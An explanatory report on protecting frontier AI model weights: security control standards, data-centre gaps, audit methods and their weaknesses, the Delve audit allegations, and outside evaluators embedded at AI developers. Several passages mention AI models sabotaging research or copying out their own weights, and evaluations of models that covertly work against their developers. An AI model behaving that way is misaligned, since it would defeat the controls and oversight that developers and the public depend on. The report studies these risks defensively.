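The 2024 benchmarks were often too brief to audit. "Insider threat program", for instance, gives an auditor little to test. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, proposes 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted them from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so developers and auditors who already use it can reuse much of their work.

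The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. They average more than eight per vector, although one control can help against several attacks. The figure of 31 doesn't follow directly from the 2024 table, where 29 vectors score above 1 for OC3 and 19 score 3 or more. RAND presumably revised the list or the estimates, so an auditor should not use the old table to decide which attacks the new controls cover.

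The link between attacks and controls has to be specific to be useful. In a separate table, RAND links encrypting the weights and restricting access to authorised staff with threats such as "Model Theft". That label describes an outcome but not how an attacker would achieve it, so an auditor could not tell whether the controls should protect against a stolen password, a bribed administrator or a flaw in the storage software. Encryption would do little against a bribed administrator who can also use the key.

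RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months. Even over twelve months, a developer starting from nothing would have to introduce about five controls a week, though most developers will already have some of them. The estimate covers only putting the controls in place, so an auditor checking whether they work over time would also need logs from a later period.

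RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, but Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded sophisticated insiders. A developer could therefore fully meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3.

### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe what a developer would need to defend against the strongest attackers. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the standard. Version 0.1, from March 2026, is an overlay on SP 800-53 with 43 controls from ten of the catalogue's families, including access control, personnel security and supply chain.

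The standard focuses on controls that take years to prepare, such as where to build, what to ask of chip makers and how to vet staff. A developer can change a password rule in a day, but it cannot quickly add a security feature to a chip or shielding to a finished building.

Its central idea is the weight enclave, an isolated network in a single building that holds the most sensitive models. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and researchers cannot write and run code interactively. The enclave sits inside a larger network with no outside connections, where researchers and AI models can run experiments more freely.

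Control SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, shows what an overlay can add. SP 800-53 requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and test for it at a frequency it chooses. Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying the weights takes too long even if nobody notices the theft. NIST's sample for its AI overlays applied the control only to deployment and maintenance, while the SL5 Standard also applies it to training.

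For a two-terabyte model to take a year to copy, outgoing traffic would have to stay below about 63 kilobytes a second, enough for roughly 16,000 tokens of plain text a second at four bytes per token. If a thief could first compress the weights to a quarter of their size, copying them would take three months. The authors acknowledge that limiting outgoing traffic works only when the model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

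The control sets do not specify the exact limit or how often to test it, so two developers could both satisfy the control with very different limits. To judge a limit, an auditor would have to compare it with the size of the smallest useful form of the model and the time the developer needs to notice a theft.

Control SC-49 is more definite. It requires AI accelerators (the specialised chips that run models) to be separate from the host (the ordinary computer that directs them). The accelerator blocks the host from reading memory that contains sensitive data, and even an administrator with full control of the host cannot turn this block off. An intruder who takes over the host should therefore be unable to read the weights.

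The overlay also includes two-person approval, which is not in any of NIST's three baselines. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two people must hold the highest of five staff sensitivity levels. Two-person approval directly addresses the risk of one employee copying the weights alone, but not of two employees working together.

Version 0.1 leaves out most of the ordinary controls that a secure developer needs. Later versions are meant to add them from existing high-security baselines, so a developer that passed an audit of all 43 current controls would not have reached SL5. The standard also has no controls specific to AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out, which it treats as a form of insider risk. It doesn't cover public services either, because its network has no publicly accessible parts. It is mainly meant for companies whose models do AI research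 internally.

The paper leaves several questions open. It expresses doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and existing tools cannot reliably detect malicious training data from a sophisticated attacker. The standard also lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager accredit its facilities, and it is unresolved whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. At this level it would be weak evidence for an auditor, since either official has a direct interest in the result.

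RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities for running finished models at SL5, with strictly separated systems and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND says developers can build these facilities now with proven technology, a more optimistic view than it took of SL5 in 2024. But the newer claim applies to facilities with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, which would not suit researchers who change their code every day. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

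### Confidential computing

Encryption usually protects data while it is stored or moving, but a program normally has to decrypt the data to use it. An intruder with enough control of an ordinary server can then read the weights. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data during computation as well. RAND placed it at SL4, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

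In the design Thiergart and colleagues describe, each accelerator has a secret identity key from the factory. When it starts, it records which firmware it has loaded and signs the record with a protected key. The system that holds the weights checks this record before sending them, a step called attestation. The weights then pass through the host in encrypted form. The accelerator blocks the host's access to its memory, decrypts the weights and runs the model. It encrypts the results before the host can reach them.

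The products on sale in early 2026 did not fully meet this design. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, relied on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Commercial products were also not designed to resist physical attacks, while SL5 has to protect against states that can get into the building or alter a chip before delivery.

An intruder can also exploit permitted code. Each operation on the accelerator may be signed and harmless by itself, but an intruder on the host could run several in an order that leaks data. One proposed remedy is for the accelerator's firmware to accept only approved sequences. Another is to combine operations into larger programs that the developer checks as a whole. The standard describes both as promising, but lists as an open question whether they will work for training and research.

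An auditor who finds that a developer "uses confidential computing" should also establish whether the feature is on for every machine that loads the weights, and whether a machine that fails attestation is refused them. The SL5 Standard includes a useful test in which the developer checks, on a sample of new accelerators, that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Confidential computing would not stop an attacker who reconstructs a model from its answers, because those answers leave the system legitimately.

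### What is different about an AI data centre

A list of controls based on attacks shows what a thief might do, but some controls are hard to apply to the machines that train models. Guo and Tomlinson's draft SP 800-239 for NIST and the Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis help explain why.

Both studies start from the accelerators and the networks between them. Guo and Tomlinson describe links that join accelerators within a rack, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and links that join machines in different racks. The accelerators also keep model weights in their own fast memory, so a complete list of where the weights are has to include this memory as well as the checkpoint files. The SL5 Standard requires accelerators to encrypt what they send each other over chip-to-chip links. This protects against someone tapping the cable, but it does not reveal a compromised accelerator.

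The management network gives an attacker a way around many of these protections. Guo and Tomlinson identify threats to each server's management controller and to the firmware that starts the machine. The foundation adds that accelerators, network cards and switches run firmware that the developer has to trust. Only a few companies make the main components, so buyers have little power to demand changes. An auditor can check that the developer installs only signed firmware, but a signature shows only who released the firmware, which may still have flaws.

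AI data centres also differ in their shared storage, which keeps large amounts of raw data, such as video and documents, in several layers. They take in data from outside, sometimes while answering a user, and may share models with other organisations. Each of these exchanges could let malicious data in or weights out. Under the SL5 Standard, all outside data would stay in a separate area until it passes screening. This is workable for a training set prepared weeks in advance, but much harder for a service that looks up live documents for each answer.

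Security measures can also reduce performance. Designers of AI data centres develop hardware and software together to maximise speed, and the foundation warns that monitoring tools used in ordinary offices may not keep up with the traffic. Stopping a cluster to investigate an intrusion also loses valuable computing time. Managers will be tempted to switch off controls that slow down training or to delay a shutdown. An auditor should look for exceptions granted during large training runs and ask who has the authority to stop a run.

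The two studies omit different areas. Guo and Tomlinson cover both training and running finished models, but not buildings, suppliers or staff. These correspond to three categories in RAND's list, which contain 15 of its 38 vectors. The foundation considers hardware suppliers and leaked emissions, but only for data centres used for training. It also considers sabotage, including altered checkpoints, which RAND's list of theft vectors omits.

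The foundation recommends adding AI-specific overlays to existing standards. This is reasonable, but an overlay can't make a control work on hardware that doesn't support it, so some gaps will close only when manufacturers change their products.

### If the list or the estimates are wrong

If a control set is derived from a list of attacks and the list omits one, the developer may have no control against it, and an audit based on the same list won't reveal the gap. RAND assumed that unknown vectors exist, particularly among those available to states. It also mostly assumed that a state attacker would be a foreign country working in secret. A developer would find it harder to protect itself in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organisations inside the country.

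One possible gap in RAND's list of 38 attack vectors is an AI model that copies out its own weights. Background checks and employee training would not prevent this, but a hardware limit on outgoing data would help because it slows any large transfer, whether a person or a program sends it. Controls at points that attacks must pass through therefore depend less on a complete list than controls against a single method. However, a limit on outgoing data cannot stop someone from carrying out a disk.

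RAND also requires several independent layers of defence against unknown threats. Suppose each of two layers fails against one attack in ten. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in one attack out of a hundred. But if a shared flaw opens both in one attack out of twenty, the combined failure rate is at least five times as high. The SL5 Standard tries to avoid shared flaws on links between buildings by requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers. An auditor should check whether other "independent" layers share an administrator, a login system or a piece of software.

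The feasibility scores can also go out of date. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark the search for zero-days, although AI models are increasingly able to find flaws in code.

If AI tools let OC2 attackers find zero-days as easily as RAND thought OC3 attackers could in 2024, their score would rise from 2 to 4 and their chance of success from 20–40% to 60–80%. RAND's rule would not move any measure, because the score was already above 1. A developer could therefore pass the same SL2 audit while facing at least 1.5 times the previous risk from this attack.

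A smaller change in a different row could affect the levels more. Buying or building a large supply of zero-days scores 1 for OC2 and 2 for OC3. If AI tools raised the OC2 score to 2, the rule would move the protections against this attack from SL3 down to SL2. Developers that had met the old SL2 would lack protections they need against OC2 attackers.

Cheaper attacks also make attackers harder to classify, since RAND defined OC4 and OC5 partly by budget and number of skilled people. A small criminal group with capable AI tools might do the work of 100 specialists but would still lack a state's legal protection and access to communication networks. Classifying the group as OC4 would overstate some of its abilities, while OC3 would understate others. An auditor would do better to estimate the group's chances of success separately for each attack, and to give the date of those estimates beside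 any claim that the developer has reached a particular security level.

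## Examination by auditors through documents, interviews and samples

A developer that adopts RAND's 262 controls, or any other set, still has to show that it operates them. Auditors mostly check this by reading documents, interviewing staff and examining samples of records. The value of their work depends on how closely they look, which records they sample and how free they are to report what they find.

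### One control, step by step

NIST's SP 800-53A, a companion to the SP 800-53 catalogue, has a procedure for assessing each control. NIST describes the procedures as a starting point that assessors can adapt. Assessors examine material such as policies, settings and logs, interview the people who operate the control, and test the control by running it and comparing the result with the expected one.

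AC-6(7), the control on reviewing privileges, has blanks that a developer might fill in with, for example, "every seven days" and "every account that can read the weights". SP 800-53A splits the control into statements that an assessor can find true or false. The assessor first confirms that the developer has defined the interval and the accounts. The assessor then checks that someone reviewed the accounts at that interval to see whether they still needed their access, and that someone removed or changed any access that was no longer necessary.

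For January to June, the assessor asks for the access policy, the 26 weekly review records, the records of removed accounts and an export of the weight store's live permission list. The export includes the personal account that an administrator added for an engineer on 14 March. All 26 review records are signed, but the account does not appear in any of them.

In an interview, an assessor asks the employee who reviews the weekly list of accounts where the list comes from, and learns that it comes from the system staff use to request access. An administrator had added an account directly in the storage software to fix an urgent fault, so that account never appeared on the list, and the reviewer signed 16 incomplete lists in good faith.

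To test the process, the assessor could ask the company to add a harmless dummy account in the same way. If the next review also misses it, the problem is in how the company produces the list, so telling reviewers to be more careful won't help.

The assessor records each statement as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Here the developer satisfies the statements on defining the interval and the accounts, but not the one on review, because its reviews left out an account that could read the weights. An assessor can also record "other than satisfied" when there was too little information to decide, so readers need the stated reason to interpret the finding.

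Assessors also choose how thorough to be. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 3.2.3.2* summarises the choice as basic, focused or comprehensive, along with the size of the sample. In a basic examination, an assessor might check only the 26 signatures, and the control would pass. An assessor who drew five of the 26 reviews at random would have a better than 99% chance of getting at least one from after 14 March, but would notice the problem only by comparing that review with the store's own records. Examining the reviews more closely would therefore help much more here than drawing a larger sample.

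For AC-3, a related control that requires systems to enforce approved access, the security company UpGuard suggests using an export of the role settings and a list of approved authorisations that includes service accounts as evidence. Anyone who compared the two would find the engineer's account in minutes. When NIST published a draft of the current edition of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it warned that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork".

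### How specific the guidelines for AI developers are

The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines for model providers are the nearest equivalent written for AI. Some give auditors much more detailed instructions than others. AIS-04, on secure development, is the most detailed of those on auditing and application security. Under it, auditors interview the people who lead model development, read the policies and obtain a complete inventory of the models that the company developed or changed during the audit period. They then sample these models and look for evidence on each, such as threat models, scanning reports and records of fixes.

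Auditors should compare the company's list of models with its training job logs, model repositories and deployment pipelines, because a company can leave a model off the list by mistake or on purpose. The same method would work for the weight store. An auditor could compare the list of checkpoints with the logs of the jobs that wrote them, and ask where any checkpoints missing from the list are.

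AIS-04 calls for a "representative sample" but gives no size, so one auditor could check three models and another thirty. SP 800-53A also leaves the sample size to the assessor, but it splits each control into statements that each get their own finding, which makes it easier to see where two assessors disagreed.

Other guidelines are much less detailed. Under AIS-08, which covers API security, auditors verify that "measures and processes exist" for a list of subjects, including model theft, and that the company reviews them at least once a year. An auditor could verify the first by reading a policy. AIS-08 does not define adequate protection, so two competent auditors could follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same developer. Under AIS-05, auditors are to ensure that adversarial testing, such as model extraction, takes place, but the guideline does not specify how thorough the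 testing should be.

### What a clean sample can show

Suppose a developer approved 1,000 requests for access between January and June. An auditor draws 25 at random and finds that every one has a stated reason, a second person's consent and an expiry date. If the true share of faulty approvals is *p*, the chance that a random approval is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* approvals in a sample are sound is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the fault rate:

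*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 25 approvals, the bound is about 11%. If the true fault rate were higher, a sample of 25 would be fault-free less than 5% of the time. The table shows the bound for larger samples.

| Approvals checked, all sound | 95% upper bound on the fault rate | Faulty approvals this allows among 1,000 | Chance of drawing one particular approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 113 | 2.5% |
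| 60 | 4.9% | 49 | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 | 30% |

The formula treats the 1,000 approvals as a very large pool, so the bound is slightly too high when the sample is a big part of the pool. It also assumes the sample is random, so the calculation is invalid if the company chooses the 25 approvals.

Samples like these work well for routine errors. If managers forget to put an expiry date on one approval in ten, a sample of 25 has a 93% chance of including at least one with the date missing. The auditor learns roughly how common the mistake is. The company can then train its managers or make the date compulsory, and a few remaining errors do limited harm.

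A very low fault rate gives little assurance when a thief will search for faults and needs only one to steal the whole model. If exactly one of the 1,000 approvals gives an outsider access to the weights, a sample of 25 has a 2.5% chance of including it. Even a sample of 300 would probably miss it.

The access path may not be in the pool of approvals. Nobody approved the engineer's account through the request system, so all 1,000 approvals could be in order while that account reads checkpoints every night. To find it, the auditor has to start from the accounts that can read the store and ask for the approval behind each. If only a few dozen accounts can read the weights, the auditor can check them all instead of sampling, and software can do much of the comparison.

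Even a check of every access record would miss some of the ways an attacker could copy the files. For example, a job scheduler may have properly approved access to the files but let any researcher direct it to copy them. The record contains no error for an auditor to find, so someone has to work out what an attacker could do with the scheduler's access.

### SOC 2 opinions and ISO certificates

Only a licensed accounting firm can issue a SOC 2 report, and it must follow the AICPA's attestation standards. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company describes its system fairly and has designed suitable controls as of one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, typically between three and twelve months. A Type II report for January to June could have covered the engineer's account if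 the auditor had compared the right lists, but a Type I report dated 1 March could not have.

A Type II report includes the auditor's tests and their results. When a control did not work as the company described, the auditor records an exception. For example, one of 25 access approvals might lack a second person's consent. That exception would raise the upper bound on the fault rate from about 11% to about 18%.

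An exception does not automatically change the auditor's opinion. The auditor considers how serious it is and whether another control made up for it. If the company still met the criterion, the opinion can be unqualified, or "clean". If it did not, the auditor may give a qualified opinion, which means the controls were effective except in a stated respect. Serious and widespread problems lead to an adverse opinion. If the auditor cannot get enough evidence, they may issue a disclaimer, which gives no opinion.

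People who want to know how well model weights are protected should read the exceptions even in a clean report. An auditor might accept that a quarterly review compensates for a missing account approval, because the review would eventually find the account. That is reasonable for many business systems, but for a weight store the review could come far too late, since a thief may need only hours or days to copy the files.

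ISO/IEC 27001 certification has two stages. In the first, auditors from a certification body read a company's documents, including its scope, risk assessment and statement of applicability, and decide whether it is ready. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the management system works in practice. The company must correct a major nonconformity, such as the absence of a working review process, before it gets the certificate. For a minor one, a plan to correct it can be enough. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year.

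Because ISO/IEC 27001 covers a management system, its auditors are particularly interested in how a company handles its mistakes. If the developer found the engineer's account in September, traced the cause and changed how it produces the review list, the auditors might count this as evidence that the system works. Outsiders usually wouldn't learn of it, because they see the certificate and not the audit report. A SOC 2 Type II report gives its readers more information than the certificate does.

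### The cloud provider's part of the system

A developer that rents its machines cannot show that the provider's guards check badges or that technicians wipe old disks. In SOC 2, the provider is a subservice organisation, which the audit can handle in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the auditor examines the provider's relevant controls as part of the same audit. Under the carve-out method, which is much more common with large cloud companies, the auditor excludes those controls, and the report lists the ones the developer assumes the provider operates.

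The developer then relies on the provider's SOC 2 report, in which the provider typically assumes that its customers control their own accounts, set permissions correctly and protect their passwords. A weight store is secure only if the developer's assumptions about the provider and the provider's assumptions about its customers both hold. Both reports can be clean and still miss a control, for example if each company believes that the other reviews the accounts of the provider's support engineers.

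Before relying on the provider's report, an auditor or customer has to check that it covers the right services, data centres and dates. A large cloud company's report may cover its standard storage service but not a cluster it built for one AI developer. The provider's and developer's reports also often cover different dates. If the provider's report ends in March and the developer's in June, the provider may state in a letter that nothing important changed in between, but no auditor has tested that claim. The provider may also carve out one of its own suppliers, such as the building's owner, from its report.

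Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, recommends asking whether a report covers the systems a customer depends on, how old the testing is and what has changed since. It also suggests being curious about reports of "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations. The advice followed accusations that one company had helped to produce audit reports without real audits.

### The Delve affair

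Delve is a start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. It went through the accelerator Y Combinator and raised money at a $300 million valuation. Sherry reported in *The Delve Scandal*, for the magazine Inc., that an anonymous Substack account published a long accusation against the company on 18 March 2026.

*Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) alleges that the company Delve supplied made-up evidence of board meetings and tests and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself. The account also claims that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months used one of two audit firms, which approved the reports without checking them properly. The writers say they worked for Delve's customers and compared notes after its clients' audit reports leaked. One of them describes an offer that fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, with an ISO/IEC 27001 certification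 and a 200-hour penetration test added.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recounts that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical language, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports had the same auditor conclusions word for word, including one conclusion that was missing the same word each time.

These similarities suggest a shared template, but they do not by themselves show that nobody tested the controls. Auditors use standard wording for their opinions, and a firm may reuse its descriptions of common tests. Identical conclusions about 259 different companies are harder to explain. The allegation that someone wrote the conclusions before the clients had submitted evidence is more serious, because an auditor who signed such a report would have had no basis for the opinion. Other people can check the similarities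 using the posted links to the leaked reports, but an investigator would need the audit firms' working papers to find out what testing took place.

Delve denied the accusations. According to IANS, it said that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates, and that customers can choose their own auditors. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the founders also claimed to be the victims of a cyberattack. A cyberattack would explain how the reports got out, but not why they looked alike.

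Delve promised to remove substandard audit firms from its network, offer free repeat audits and penetration tests, and make clear that its templates are only starting points, according to a summary of TechCrunch's coverage by UDLAP, a Mexican university. Karun Kaushik, one of the founders, admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. In doing so, the company admitted that some of the audit firms were not good enough, but it did not admit fraud.

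The Tech reported that Y Combinator dropped Delve. An investor can leave to protect its reputation, so the decision does not show whether the allegations are true. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a proposed class action that accuses Delve, the recruiting company Mercor and the software supplier LiteLLM of negligently failing to protect personal information. The plaintiffs still have to prove these claims. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, wrote on 21 May that the allegations against Delve remained unproven. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers, so he has a commercial interest in arguing that SOC 2 is broken, but not in saying that the case is still open.

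The Delve clients the anonymous authors name are mostly start-ups, such as Lovable and Cluely. Frontier developers are exposed mainly through their suppliers. Mercor, for instance, provides training data to large AI companies and works with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). A developer that accepts a supplier's SOC 2 report without reading it relies on an auditor it did not choose.

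### The auditor's incentives

The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports many exceptions may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Some compliance software vendors, which also have an interest in a quick result, refer their customers to a network of audit firms. A firm that depends on these referrals has a reason to keep the vendor happy too.

Accountants had complained about this before the Delve post. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported that dozens of vendors were competing, some promising results in weeks or even hours. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that any five reports from some providers would be identical except for the client's logo. Most of the people quoted work for firms that compete with these providers and charge more, so they have their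 own reasons to complain. They also accepted that the tools are useful, for example in letting auditors collect evidence directly from a client's systems instead of asking for dozens of screenshots.

The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains how the AICPA's code of conduct applies to deals between auditors and software vendors. The auditor, not the vendor, must set the examination fee. Vendor deadlines that leave no room for the auditor's judgement can threaten independence, as can a vendor's right to sit in on discussions with the client. An auditor who cannot reduce a serious threat to an acceptable level must turn down the work or stop. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) says that scope, timing, evidence and conclusions have to stay independent of the commercial relationship.

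These rules give an honest auditor good grounds for resisting pressure, but they do little about a dishonest one unless somebody checks the work. Peer review is meant to provide this check by having one accounting firm inspect a sample of another's audits, normally every three years. According to Pearlman's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols, so it could sign many SOC 2 reports before anyone checks one.

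AICPA's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles* refers to a December 2022 alert about auditors who rely too much on information from SOC 2 tools without testing whether it is complete and accurate. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that in May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable, reviewers may compare several files, often about five. Audits with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards if the auditor failed to respond to each client's own risks. The article does not name Delve, and the new instructions are not a finding against it.

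Comparing five files should easily catch a firm that copies nearly everything, but is much less likely to catch one that copies only some of its work. If one report in ten is a copy and the reviewer draws five at random, the chance of getting at least two copies to compare is about 8%. If half are copies, it is about 81%. Reviewers can improve these odds by picking the fastest and cheapest audits first.

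Legal liability gives auditors another reason to be careful. State boards of accountancy can discipline them, and Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that accountants can be liable for false claims a third party makes on their behalf. But someone has to discover the bad audit and show that it caused a loss, and neither may happen if a thief copies model weights without leaving a trace. The people harmed by a stolen model may also never have seen the audit report, which would make it harder for them to sue the auditor.

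For ISO/IEC 27001, national accreditation bodies assess the certification bodies and observe some of their audits. A customer can check whether the body that issued a certificate is accredited for that standard. A certificate from an unaccredited body may look much the same, but only the body's reputation supports it.

These safeguards all concern the quality of the audit within its scope. A peer reviewer could find a SOC 2 audit of a developer's API excellent and have no reason to object that it left out the training cluster. Outsiders who want an auditor to examine the checkpoint store need enough influence over the developer, through a contract or the law, to have the store included.

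## Inside access to frontier developers and the duty to be audited

An auditor cannot find a fault in a system that the developer won't let them inspect. If the developer shows the auditor only its access policy for the weight store, even a skilled and honest auditor will miss the engineer's forgotten account. The account is easy to find if the auditor also gets the store's live permission list.

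Even an accurate report can also mislead its readers if the auditor had limited access. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part of a company as true of the whole. For example, a developer may have dozens of versions of its models, including research models and copies in a customer's data centre, so an audit of the best-known product can miss the riskiest copy. A company can also protect its public API well but its weight storage badly, and a thief who gets into the storage can take the weights without using the API. According to the paper, at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

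### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how far readers can rely on an audit. RAND's security levels instead measure how well a developer is protected. An audit at a high AAL could therefore establish with great confidence that a company's security is very poor.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Deception it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
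| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Models through an API, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2: moderate | At least several months | Samples of training logs, records of computing use, past incidents, staff from several departments | Long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | All models and training data, any system or decision, internal messages about safety and security | Compromised monitoring systems, collusion between several parties, tampered hardware |
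| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, short-notice inspections, hardware samples | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. They can notice glaring gaps between its policies and its documents, but not between its documents and what its staff do. The engineer describes a gap of the second kind, so an AAL-1 audit would probably miss it.

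At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. The paper lists basic failures of security controls among the problems auditors can detect. But they still work from samples and assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they would find the account only if they happened to examine the weight store.

AAL-3 auditors directly verify all material parts of the company's security protocols and keep monitoring them. An AAL-4 audit is designed to work even if the company is trying to cheat. Auditors might take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting a theft or undeclared computing power.

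Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general because it is the best that current practice achieves. Evaluators have already run pilots at this level, which the paper estimates would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 each. An AAL-1 audit has large gaps, but it provides more evidence than a company's self-assessment.

The researchers recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that had a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors can tell whether a company follows its own rules in the areas they examine. An audit at this level might cost $1 million or more. In January 2026, the researchers expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3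 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain.

AAL-1 is a low minimum for security. If a developer says its controls would stop an organised criminal group, an AAL-1 auditor would have to take the company's word about most of those controls. Several contributors to the paper have an interest in its recommendations because they work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI developers and would benefit from deeper access. However, the limits of each level follow mostly from what the auditor can see.

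### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carried out the first one at a frontier developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more of these assessments.

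On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

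METR controls what it publishes, except that Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The German site appdated places Faculty, Accenture's AI business, in this tier.

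From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's account, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

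METR disclosed this and told readers which evidence it could and could not discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's warning that the redactions included findings that most informed its conclusions. Readers know that evidence is missing but still have to trust METR's judgement. The right to redact anything non-public is much broader than the one Anthropic described in October, perhaps because the study had started two months earlier.

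Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, a comparison Anthropic itself had made. He is right that six people cannot review everything a frontier developer does. But one or two could check every account that can read the weight store, so the team's size matters less if its task is narrow.

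### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers them access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with its researchers, depending on the assessment.

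| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | A team of six for four months, with access to agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Freedom to choose what to investigate in one assessment; the scope of the other was still under discussion |
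| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the best documented. OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulties, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo can interview.

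A company has a lot of influence over an audit if it chooses the interviewees. In the running example, if the assessor met the employee who reviewed the weekly list of accounts but not the administrator who had bypassed it, the assessor would hear a reassuring but false account of the control.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Under similar terms, an auditor who heard that several administrators shared a password would need login records or the company's attestation before publishing it.

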